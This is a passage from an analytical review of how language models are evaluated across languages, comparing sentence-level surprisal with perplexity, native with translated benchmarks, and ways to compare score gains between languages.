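The ranking of languages by sentence total also changed more between text collections than the other rankings did. The researchers see this as a strength because the total responds to a text's content, while the other measures mostly reflect its length. Still, anyone who ranks languages on one collection should expect a different order on another.

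### How many sentences are enough?

Even a good measure could give different results with a different translator. To test this, the researchers compared English news sentences with two independent German translations. They also built an easiest and a hardest German version by taking, for each sentence, the translation with the lower or higher sentence total. English had a lower total than all four German versions. With perplexity, which language ranked lower could depend on the translation, especially for models with larger vocabularies.

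The researchers then drew 15 random samples at each of several sizes. The order of English and German was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and became stable at around 500. This figure applies to one pair of languages and one size of gap. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so a gap half as large would need about 2,000 sentences, roughly all that FLORES-200 has for a language.

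Adding sentences to the test also does not remove a consistent difference between translators. If the German translator always adds a few explanatory words and the Finnish one never does, the German total will be too high however many sentences are included.

### A check against training data

BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, allows a different check because its developers published what they trained it on. English made up 31.3% of the data and Chinese 18.3%, while Arabic made up less than 1% and Russian was almost absent. If more training data leads to better predictions, the four languages should rank in that order.

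Only the sentence total produced this ranking. Perplexity ranked Russian first, although BLOOM's training data contained hardly any. Bits per byte and bits per character both ranked Chinese last. Two other models with documented training data, XGLM and mGPT, gave similar results.

This is good evidence against perplexity, which failed an easy test, but weaker evidence for the sentence total. Four languages can be ranked in only 24 ways, and even a crude measure should distinguish a language that supplied a third of the training data from one that supplied almost none. The check does not show whether the total can rank French and German correctly when a model has seen plenty of both.

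### Is parallel text enough?

The case for the sentence total assumes that translations with the same meaning should be equally predictable for equally good models. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux reject this assumption in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025). A model learns how likely particular words are to follow one another, and a Spanish text and its English translation contain different words with different probabilities. In their view, parallel text keeps the meaning constant but not what the model predicts.

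They illustrate this with a Spanish question about playing chess, which they give an invented perplexity of 20. An English model might have a perplexity of 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both are acceptable translations, so the choice between them decides which model looks better.

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested the idea on about 2,000 English news sentences. Each had two German translations, plus a paraphrase of each translation that changed the wording as much as possible. They called a sentence inconsistent if its English score fell between the German scores, because which language scored better would then depend on the German version used. Between 47% and 52% of the sentences were inconsistent, depending on the measure and model.

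If the five scores for each sentence had come in random order, English would have fallen between German versions 60% of the time. The observed share is not far below that, so a single sentence gives very little evidence about which language a model predicts better.

Averages were steadier. With separate English and German models, the average score per token (lower is easier) was 6.91 in English and between 6.43 and 6.64 in the four German versions, so German always looked easier. Poelman and de Lhoneux then ranked the German versions of each sentence from easiest to hardest and averaged each rank across sentences. The easiest set averaged 5.89 and the hardest 7.23, so English could look harder or easier than German depending on which set it was compared with.

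No real translator would happen to choose the most predictable of four wordings every time, so this is a worst case. But it shows that wording can change the average by more than the difference between the two languages.

*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases are looser than translations and may carry different information. "Can you play chess" might be about whether someone has a board or is free to play, while "Do you know how to play chess" is only about knowledge. The paper adds that Poelman and de Lhoneux tested the average negative log-likelihood per token, not the total for the sentence, and that this average depends on the tokenizer, as perplexity does.

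The reply is right that test sets contain translations and seldom include such extreme paraphrases. But its German experiment removed the paraphrases and also introduced the sentence total, so either change could have contributed to the stable ranking. The researchers concede that the easiest German version might have ranked below English if they had kept the paraphrases. Calculating the sentence total for all four original German versions would show how much of the disagreement remains.

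Poelman and de Lhoneux also found a case that the reply does not explain. They trained models on United Nations documents in six languages and tested them on FLORES-200. French stood out as the hardest language when languages were ranked by sentence total, even though its loss per token was lower than that of English. They attribute this to lengthy French translations. French may need more words to say the same thing, or the translators may have been wordy. Either would raise the total, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

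### What the grammar requires speakers to say

Even with ideal translations, a sentence total has two parts:

average sentence total = lowest possible average for that language + cost of the model's imperfections

The first part exists because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next, and only the second part reflects the model's skill. A difference in totals between two languages therefore measures a difference in skill only if the first part is equal in both, meaning that the two texts carry the same amount of information.

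Complicated agreement does not necessarily violate this condition. Once the subject is known, a model that has learned the agreement rule can predict the verb's ending, so the ending adds almost nothing to the sentence total. In this respect the sentence total suits Georgian or Arabic better than a minimal-pair test does.

Choices the English original leaves open are a bigger problem. A Korean verb ending shows how polite the speaker is being. If four levels of politeness were equally likely for an isolated sentence, the ending would add two bits of uncertainty that no model could eliminate. Chinese can leave out whether a noun is singular or plural, which English usually must specify, so a Chinese translation may carry less information than the original.

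*Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that its proposal assumes roughly equal amounts of information in all languages, and that linguists have found evidence both for and against this. It argues that any remaining difference at least reflects the language itself and not an engineering choice, which makes the sentence total the least biased of the common measures. That is a fair reason to prefer it to perplexity, but a higher total in Korean does not by itself show that a model is worse at Korean.

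Researchers have not settled which languages are harder to predict. Much of the debate concerns *agglutinative* languages such as Finnish and Turkish, which build long words by adding one ending after another. Some studies have found them harder than *fusional* languages such as Spanish, where one ending can express several things, while others have found no difference.

In 2025 Arnett and Bergen reported that the gap in perplexity largely disappeared once models received training data adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs. Poelman and colleagues point out that the languages, tokenizers and models also changed, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three of the study's analyses. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but if there were no real gap, one that large would arise by chance in only about one in 13 repetitions,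 so the result is poor evidence that no gap exists.

Poelman and colleagues offer another explanation. In a parallel collection of European Parliament speeches, they counted how many different tokens appear next to a given token inside words. The average was about two in English and seven in Finnish. More possible neighbours should make the next token harder to predict, but they did not test this against how actual models perform. The explanation also concerns the difficulty of predicting each token, and a language with harder tokens could still have the same total difficulty per sentence if it needed fewer of them.

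Comparing two models on the same parallel sentences avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose one model averages 60 bits per sentence in English and 80 in Korean, and another averages 58 and 68. The Korean sentences may contain extra information, but it is the same for both models, so it cannot explain why the gap between the languages is 20 bits for the first model and 10 for the second. The second model has the smaller disadvantage in Korean, though the gaps do not show how large either model's disadvantage is. The calculation requires each model's probabilities for a fixed text, which companies generally do not provide for their leading models.

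## Do tests written in each language give different results from translated ones?

A model can predict Polish text well without being able to answer the questions on a Polish driving test. Tests written in each language can cover this kind of local knowledge, because their makers start from what people in one place learn instead of from English questions. These tests also avoid translation errors, but their questions differ between languages.

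### Tests built from exams and encyclopedias

Local exams are a convenient source of questions, since schools and licensing bodies have already written them along with the answers. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages, from exams ranging from school history to medical licensing and driving. Native speakers checked about 60% of them against the original documents, and the rest came from existing exam collections.

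About a third of the questions, such as those on mathematics, need no regional knowledge. The others concern local law and procedure (18.8%), culture and history (16.4%), or subjects where the region may matter, such as business (30.4%). Romanou and colleagues labelled whole exams rather than individual questions, so a question about the bones of the hand would count as regional if it came from a national medical licensing exam.

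Scores within a language depend heavily on the subject. GPT-4o scored 43.2% on Persian certification exams but over 66% in Persian geography and sociology. At those rates, it would score about 55% on a test split evenly between certification and geography questions, and about 64% if only a tenth of the questions were certification questions. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of subjects and the difficulty of the exams differ between languages, which complicates comparisons between them.

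Tests written in each language can also have scoring faults. When the researchers let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its score rose by 17.2% in Uzbek and 13.1% in Armenian, but only 3.1% on average. In the languages with the largest gains, it often explained the background before answering, and the shorter limit cut it off.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo* from local facts. For each of 31 languages, they took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown abroad) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the team dropped everything above 3. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer, and other people reviewed them. Two more people then answered each question, and the team removed it if either gave a different answer or thought the original answer was wrong. This left 500 questions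 per language.

The team also had people translate the English questions into the other 30 languages, so a model's scores on local and translated questions can be compared within each language. They tested 11 models from 2024 or early 2025, using 250 questions of each kind per language. The two kinds of test ranked the models in the same order. In a single language, however, a model's two scores could differ by as much as 22 points, which is more than the gap of about eight points that chance can produce with so few questions.

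The gaps ran in both directions and largely cancelled out across languages, which helps explain why the ranking of models held. A developer deciding which languages to improve could still reach different conclusions from the two tests. The local scores are not necessarily the better guide, because the question writers also differ between languages. Tagalog had the second-highest average of all 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect this was because its questions were less complex.

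### Cultural knowledge in translated questions

Translated tests also contain local knowledge, but mostly from the country where the original test was written. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Global MMLU*, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and had at least three annotators judge whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said it required one of these.

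By this rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of those that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe, and 73.9% of those about Western culture were about the United States. A culturally sensitive question in the Hindi version is therefore usually about the United States, so a high score on such questions is no evidence that a model knows much about India.

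Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language, first on the whole sample and then on each type of question. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by 7.3 positions in total. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by 3.7 positions in total. They conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings.

Part of that contrast comes from the sizes of the two groups. The sample has 792 sensitive questions and 2,058 others, so the overall score mostly reflects the others. If a model scores 60% on the sensitive questions and 70% on the others, its overall score is 67.2%, which is 7.2 points from its sensitive score and 2.8 points from its score on the others. The overall score is always 2.6 times as far from the sensitive score as from the other one (2,058/792), whatever the questions are about, so a random split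 into groups of these sizes would also tend to produce more rank changes in the smaller group.

A smaller version of the test has 200 questions of each type, which removes this problem. Singh and colleagues report that rankings still varied more on the sensitive questions, especially in languages with few digital resources. This is better evidence, but a score on 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly seven points.

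The sensitive questions also cover different subjects from the others. In the full sample, humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, while science and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the others. A model that is good at history and poor at mathematics will rise in the ranking on sensitive questions even if it has no special knowledge of any culture. Ranking the models separately on sensitive and other questions within one subject would remove most of this confound.

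### Do native tests match users' preferences better?

Researchers can also judge a test by whether the models that people prefer score well on it. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models on eight translated tests with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The table shows how closely each test's ranking correlated with the Chatbot Arena ratings.

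| Test | Task | Chinese | Range over the languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School maths | 0.855 | 0.711 to 0.855 |
| ARC | School science | 0.818 | 0.735 to 0.818 |
| HellaSwag | Endings for short descriptions | – | 0.684 to 0.811 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.547 | 0.547 to 0.773 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions, translated by people | 0.487 | 0.331 to 0.487 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, translated by machine | 0.473 | 0.303 to 0.473 |
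| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.233 to 0.588 |
| XQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.110 | 0.110 to 0.301 |

For comparison, Wu and colleagues added one native test, CMMLU, which uses questions from Chinese exams. Its correlation was 0.682, well above those of the two translations of MMLU, and they conclude that localised tests are crucial.

One native test in one language is weak evidence for that. With 30 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.85 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for the machine-translated MMLU. The difference between them is somewhat more certain than these ranges suggest, because both tests used the same models. But translated maths and science tests matched users' preferences in Chinese better than the native exam did, so the choice of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the questions are translated.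 Using human rather than machine translation raised the correlation for MMLU by no more than 0.03 in any language.

A later paper, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), instead reports a slight to moderate negative correlation between users' ratings on the same website, now called LMArena, and scores on INCLUDE, even though INCLUDE is a native test. A translated maths competition gave a similar result. The paper attributes both results to the tests measuring factual recall or reasoning more than skill in a language.

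Users' votes are also a rough measure of language skill. Wu and colleagues found that writing made up 30–45% of users' requests in each of six languages. Multiple-choice exams do not test writing, whichever language they were written in.

### Predicting a native score from a translated one

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests can produce similar rankings without measuring similar things. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gold vs. Translation* that Wu and colleagues did not allow for this. Their own study covered 29 models with 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters and paired native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish with machine translations of MMLU into the same languages, making seven pairings in all.

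They first measured ranking agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, about 22 pairs changed order for Swedish exams (tau of 0.89) and about 100 for facts about Sweden (tau of 0.51).

To allow for general strength, they then fitted two formulas for predicting a model's native score:

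native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score

native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

The reading score comes from the same-language version of Belebele, a parallel reading test. These regressions are *nested*, meaning the second has every term in the first plus one more. If the second predicts native scores clearly better, the translated test provides information that size and reading skill do not.

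For the Swedish exams, the first formula explained 85.6% of the variation between models and the second explained 98.4%. The translated score accounted for the additional 12.8 percentage points, which is 89% of the variation the first formula left unexplained. The table gives this share of the unexplained variation for every pairing, because the gain in points must be small where the first formula already predicts well.

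| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Ranking agreement | Share of remaining variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 14% | 0.89 | 89% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 53% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams from INCLUDE | 69% | 0.87 | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 86% | 0.85 | 62% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 18% | Marginal |
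| Estonian exams from INCLUDE | 17% | 0.72 | 32% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 98% | 0.51 | 5% | Null |

A result counted as robust if it passed three checks: the improvement was statistically significant, d stayed above zero when the researchers resampled the models, and the result survived the removal of any one of 17 model families. The two marginal results were significant but failed at least one other check. The Danish result, for example, lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has only 224 questions, so imprecise scores may explain its weak result.

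For facts about Sweden, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.24). The plausible values of d ran from −0.10 to 0.33, so the translated score may still be useful there. With each model's English MMLU score added as a further control, the other six pairings were still significant and this one still was not.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test substitutes best for a native one when their content overlaps, and less well for local knowledge. However, the share of culturally sensitive questions is a poor guide to how well a translated test will substitute. The Norwegian quizzes had a high share but a robust result, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE had a low share but a marginal result.

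The Swedish facts test was also the only one in which models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so its content, its format or both could have caused the weak result. The Danish test has almost as many culturally sensitive questions but uses multiple choice, and its ranking agreement was much higher, so format probably played some part. Giving models the Swedish questions in both formats would show how much format affected the result.

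Even high agreement between native and translated rankings is less useful than it looks for choosing between leading models, because it comes partly from easy comparisons. A model with 0.4 billion parameters will lose to one with 70 billion on almost any test. On the Swedish exams, the native and translated tests had the same top five models, but only one model was in the top three of both.

A translated test can predict native scores even if the two tests measure different abilities. Training on more Swedish text, for example, may improve both a model's medical vocabulary and its knowledge of Swedish kings, so its scores on both tests would rise. The formula could even predict perfectly if every model scored 20 points lower on the native test, because the constant a would absorb the difference. These results therefore support using some translated tests to compare models in Swedish, but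 not comparing a Swedish score with an Estonian one. They also come from only five languages in one part of Europe and one translation system, DeepL.

### Weak language skill or missing knowledge?

Suppose a model scores 80% on an English test and 60% on a test originally written in another language. Even if the questions are equally hard, the model may understand the second language less well, or it may lack the local knowledge that test requires. To separate these explanations, researchers need to ask both general and local questions in both languages.

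| Explanation | General questions, English | General questions, local language | Local questions, English | Local questions, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker language skill | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Missing local knowledge | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Weaker language skill, but local facts easier to recall in the local language | 80% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The native test alone gives only the last column, which is the same in every row.

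INCLUDE allows a partial check, because some of its history exams cover the region and others cover the world. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds except Telugu. Since the language and subject are the same, the gap suggests that GPT-4o lacks local knowledge, unless the regional exams are harder.

MultiLoKo's local questions also exist in English translation. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's ranking of languages by average score, Bengali rose from 26th to 4th when its questions were in English, and Hindi from 14th to 5th. The models could evidently answer more questions about Bengali topics than their scores in Bengali showed. For most languages, though, models scored higher when the question was in the local language, by about six points on average for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent gain of 24 points arose only because the scoring program could not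 read its English answers.

In *MultiNRC* (2025), native speakers wrote reasoning questions and translated some of them into English. Models scored 10% higher in English on maths, but about the same in both languages on cultural reasoning. The similar scores on cultural reasoning could mean that language made no difference to those questions, or that models' weaker skill in the original language was offset by easier recall in it.

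Several studies cover all four combinations of question language and cultural content. *BertaQA* (2024) used local and global trivia in Basque and English, and found that Latxa, a model trained for Basque, did better than Llama 2 on local questions but worse on global ones. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also varied the language of a question separately from the culture it concerned.

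The largest such study is by Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, with about 80 models and 13 languages. They took general questions from Global MMLU and local ones from native tests, including INCLUDE. Using the simplest version of item response theory, they estimated each model's ability on both kinds of question in both languages, and then calculated

knowledge gap = (local-language ability − English ability, on local questions) − (local-language ability − English ability, on general questions)

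The second bracket measures language skill, so subtracting it should leave any advantage the local language gives in recalling local facts. In Telugu and Nepali, models were on average 1.22 units weaker than in English on general questions but only 0.27 weaker on local ones, a knowledge gap of 0.95. In Chinese, they were 0.44 weaker on general questions and 0.48 stronger on local ones, a gap of 0.92. The gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak language skill often hides a model's local knowledge.

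The direction of translation could produce part of this gap. The general questions were written in English, so anything lost in translation lowers the local-language score. For the local questions, which were written in the local language, it lowers the English score instead. If translation made questions 0.3 units harder in both directions, it would create a knowledge gap of 0.6 even in a model that recalled local facts equally well in both languages. If a model had seen the original questions in training, that would have a similar effect.

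To explain the whole 0.95 in Telugu and Nepali, translation would have to lower performance by almost half a unit in each direction, enough to cut a 50% chance of success to 38%. That is a large effect, especially since native speakers had approved the English versions of the local questions, so some of the advantage is probably real. Models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France also had larger knowledge gaps in their home languages than other models did. This fits with their having learned more local facts from local text, but their developers may also have trained them on more local exam questions. Adding general questions written in the local language and translated into English would show how much the direction of translation contributes.

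## When should each language have its own task?

The faults of uniform tasks suggest choosing a task for each language separately. The argument has four steps:

1. A gap between scores in two languages shows a difference in a model's behaviour only if the test works alike in both.
2. Shared label names do not guarantee that it does.
3. Forcing one set of labels on every language can distort results in some languages more than in others.
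4. Each language should therefore have a task whose labels are sound in that language.

### Testing the argument

The exact size of a gap in scores between two languages means little unless the test works the same way in both, but the direction of the gap is more reliable. Suppose a model scores 85% in English and 50% in Yoruba, and an audit shows that faulty labels and translations could explain at most 10 points of the gap. The model is then worse in Yoruba, even though the two versions of the test differ.

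There is plenty of evidence that tasks with the same label names can still differ. A country name before a noun is labelled a location in Universal NER's Chinese data but not always in its English data, and the label "hate" covers different posts in Singapore and Australia.

Shared questions can also suit some languages better than others. *Global PIQA* (2025) describes a test of everyday common sense built by more than 350 researchers. For part of it, the team translated 109 English questions into 131 language varieties. One question depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, so it would have been harder in the 25 or more varieties that use the same verb for both. The team dropped that question and five others from every language, and two more from Ekpeye, which has no words for north, south, east or west.

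How much such distortion matters depends on the task. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Scores in a given language typically differed from the average by 8 to 9 points. The combination of benchmark and language typically raised or lowered scores by another 3 to 4 points, beyond the separate effects of each.

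That suggests a modest problem, but the method cannot detect distortions that several benchmarks share. Five of the nine benchmarks for knowledge and understanding are versions of MMLU. If MMLU's American content makes all five harder in Telugu, the analysis attributes most of the loss to Telugu itself.

It also does not follow from the premises that each language needs its own task. If shared labels are unsound in Finnish, researchers could rewrite the guidelines, merge some categories or drop the faulty questions. For school maths, repairing the shared task is clearly better. A separate task is worth the extra work when a repair would change what the test measures, or when the languages do not share the grammatical rule being tested.

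A task chosen specifically for one language can still be unsound. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares training datasets in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and selects tasks separately for each language. It looks for tasks on which scores rise steadily during training, contain little noise, exceed chance and rank models consistently. A task could meet all these conditions even if native speakers would reject its labels. The conditions also exclude tasks on which every model still scores at chance, which may test the skills that models most lack in Hindi.

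### Language and task become inseparable

The main objection to separate tasks is that they completely confound language with task. If English has a reading test and Finnish a grammar test, a lower Finnish score could come from either the language or the test. *Apples to Apples?* warns that even equal scores on two localised versions of MMLU do not mean that performance is comparable, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty.

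*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which compares the steps that AI agents take in different languages, is stricter. It treats such a comparison as meaningful only if the underlying task is the same, and rules out any dataset without a key for matching items across languages. Even in Belebele, a parallel reading test, matching questions by row number paired only 51% of them correctly.

A simple formula shows what separate tasks can and cannot reveal:

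score = model effect + language-and-task effect + interaction

The model effect is how good a model is in general. The language-and-task effect is how much a language and its task together raise or lower every model's score. The interaction is whatever is peculiar to one model on one language's test. (Real scores also contain chance error.) Take two invented models:

| | English reading test | Finnish grammar test |
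|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 65% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% |

Both models score lower in Finnish than in English. They may be worse at Finnish, or the Finnish grammar test may be harder. They could even be better at Finnish than at English if the Finnish test is hard enough. Testing more models would not separate these explanations, because every Finnish score depends on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

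Comparing the two models in Finnish avoids this difficulty. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the combined effect of the language and the task, so Model A is five points better than Model B on the Finnish test. Researchers can compare a model before and after extra training in the same way.

Model A's lead is 10 points in English and 5 in Finnish. This change is an interaction, and here too we can't tell how much of it is due to the language and how much to the task. Uppadhyay and colleagues' estimates suggest whether the language or the task usually matters more. The table gives the typical size of each effect in percentage points.

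| Source of variation | Knowledge and understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 14.9 | 5.7 |
| Model on a particular benchmark | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| Model in a particular language | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Benchmark in a particular language | 3.1 | 3.6 |

On reasoning tests, a model's results vary about twice as much with the benchmark as with the language. If one model leads in Finnish and another in Korean, and the two languages have different reasoning tests, the difference is more likely to come from the tests than from the languages. The reasoning tests behind this estimate included both maths and common-sense questions, so choosing more similar tests should reduce the problem. The estimates are rough because they come from only seven models.

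*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a purely additive formula, which leaves out interactions between languages and models or between languages and tasks. The formula's errors varied more in some languages than in others, and the paper acknowledges that these interactions may be the reason.

Similar results across models also can't show whether a score gap comes from the language or the task. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the ranking of languages by score on each benchmark tends to be similar across models, and concluded that the gaps are systematic. But one benchmark, INCLUDE, uses different exams in each language. A hard Persian exam would lower every model's Persian score and produce the same pattern.

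Parallel items allow a more direct estimate of the effect of language. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) describes a regression that estimates this effect while giving each item its own difficulty, which is possible only when some items appear in more than one language. Requiring answers in Spanish or Chinese instead of English lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points, while changing the language of the instructions made almost no difference.

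### Does an effect recur in every language?

Language-specific tasks are well suited to showing that an effect recurs. If a training method raises scores in ten languages, each with its own task, a quirk of one task can't explain all ten results. But if the method fails only in Finnish, either the language or the Finnish task could be responsible.

Counting the languages with statistically significant results can overstate how widely an effect holds, because some may be significant by chance. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) proposes partial conjunction testing, which gives a lower limit on the number of languages with a real effect. One version sorts the p-values from N languages from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position u by N − u + 1. The limit is the last position before a product exceeds 0.05. Here is an invented example with five languages:

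| Position (u) | p-value | Multiplied by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

Four results are significant on their own, but the test supports only the claim that there is an effect in at least three of the five languages. The test doesn't require a common scale, so each p-value can come from a different task.

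Showing an effect in every language is much harder, because every result must be significant. If an effect is real in ten languages and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, all ten studies will detect it only 11% of the time. Detecting it in eight of the ten is therefore quite compatible with an effect in all of them.

An effect can recur across languages and still differ greatly in size. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, separated variation between languages from chance variation within each one. They tested four models on XQuAD, a parallel set of questions about short passages. A model's scores typically varied by 5 to 12 points between languages, while repeating the test with different samples of questions and answers changed a score by only about one point. Testing more questions per language would therefore add little information about how a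 model performs in untested languages.

An average across languages can also hide the fact that different models do better in different languages. Between Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, one led by 20.4 points in Hindi and the other by 6.4 points in German. The standard errors were 0.9 and 1.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the reversal.

### Which language gained more?

Comparing the sizes of two gains is harder than showing that both occurred. For example, extra training might raise a model's score from 90% to 95% on an English test and from 50% to 60% on a Finnish one.

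| Measure | English gain | Finnish gain |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Finnish gained more in percentage points, but English gained more on the other two measures. The *log-odds* of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the English gain is ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10), or 0.75.

Log-odds are a good way to compare gains when scores start at different levels because, in the simplest version of item response theory, the same improvement in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever a model starts, provided all the questions are equally hard. The English gain of 0.75 in log-odds would have taken the Finnish score from 50% to 68%, so the actual Finnish rise to 60% looks smaller than the English one.

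This reasoning assumes that both tests have the same discrimination, meaning that they separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If the Finnish test's discrimination were 54% of the English test's, equal improvements in ability would produce exactly these scores. Discrimination barely carried over between translations of the same maths problems, so there is little reason to expect it to match in two unrelated tests.

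Guessing can change the comparison too. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* adjusts scores for the number of answer options:

adjusted score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

If the English test has four options and the Finnish one has two, the English score, adjusted for guessing, rises from 0.87 to 0.93 and the Finnish one from 0 to 0.20. The initial 0 means the Finnish model was doing no better than guessing. The adjustment removes the advantage of having fewer options, but it doesn't make the questions equally hard.

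Both languages clearly improved in this example, but the scores cannot show which improved more. A paper should give the scores before and after training, so readers can see how the answer depends on the way improvement is measured.

### A shared core with local additions

Researchers can keep some comparability by combining a parallel test with native questions. *Global PIQA* does this with 103 translated questions and another 100 native questions for each language. The translated questions are for comparing languages, and the native ones show how models handle local life. The table gives the best model's score on each part for four languages. It also gives scores adjusted for guessing, because the translated questions have four options and the native ones have two.

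| Language | Translated | Native | Translated, adjusted | Native, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 0.11 | 0.30 |

*Global PIQA* interprets the drops in Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that the models' cultural knowledge is weaker than their language ability. Adjusting for guessing makes both drops larger. It also shows that the best model's native Ekpeye score of 65% is not far above chance.

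The drops could still have another cause. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that its native questions vary a good deal in difficulty, so the Lingala questions may be harder. Testing models on the dataset's English translations, which exist for most languages, would help show whether the models' weak Lingala caused the drop, although most of the translators were not professionals.

### Several tasks, or one shared sample

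Using several tasks in each language makes comparisons between models less dependent on any one test. Uppadhyay and colleagues estimate that the choice of a single reasoning test typically shifts the gap between two models by about 17 points. Averaging four tests would reduce that shift to about 8 points if the shifts are independent.

*Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) applies this idea to Slavic languages. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers, which search engines can use to find similar passages. Its method scores how consistently a model ranks near the top across a language's tasks, and lowers the score where few tasks exist. Ranks don't need a common scale, but they are hard to compare when the available models differ between tasks, because third place means less among five models than among fifty.

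Using several tasks per language does not solve the problem of ranking languages. If the four available Czech tests are easier than the four Slovene ones, the difference in difficulty remains when the scores are averaged for each language.

Researchers could also keep a local test for each language and label a smaller set of parallel texts under one guideline. *Apples to Apples?* recommends balanced, consistently annotated parallel data for grammar tests. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025) uses a similar design. It has 235 documents with versions in several languages, and annotators use one scale from 1 to 5 to mark where two versions differ in meaning. For each language pair, two people labelled the same 25 pairs of texts so the team could check whether they applied the scale consistently.

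Suppose a model scores 85% on an English test and 70% on a Finnish one, each with its own labels. On 300 parallel sentences labelled under a shared guideline, it scores 85% in English and 84% in Finnish. Most of the 15-point gap then probably comes from differences between the first two tests. With 300 sentences, the difference on the shared sample has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a modest difference in skill remains possible.

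This check takes less work than relabelling everything, but it relies on the shared sample just as item response theory relies on anchor items. If the sample contains only easy sentences, the check may miss a real weakness in Finnish.

### IndQA, HELM Arabic and WMT 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test with 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. Experts wrote the questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They also wrote a rubric for each question, and a language model uses it to grade the answers. OpenAI states that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages, and plans to use it to track improvement within a model family.

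OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer well. Like the grammar sentences that Burkert and colleagues selected for difficulty, these questions may therefore be harder in the languages the models handle best. OpenAI warns that the selection could put its models at a disadvantage against other companies'.

The selection also complicates measuring progress, the use that OpenAI recommends. Questions qualified because models failed them, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. A new model of equal ability would get some of these questions right and appear to have improved. Comparing two models that OpenAI did not use for selection would measure progress more fairly.

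*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) presents a leaderboard for Arabic alone. It combines seven tests, including school exams, grammar questions, safety questions and a human translation of MMLU. Answer options are labelled with Arabic letters, which is closer to how Arabic speakers would use a model. A model from Arabic.AI, which helped produce the leaderboard, had the highest average and came first on six of the seven tests. The leaderboard publishes every prompt and answer, so readers can check this result.

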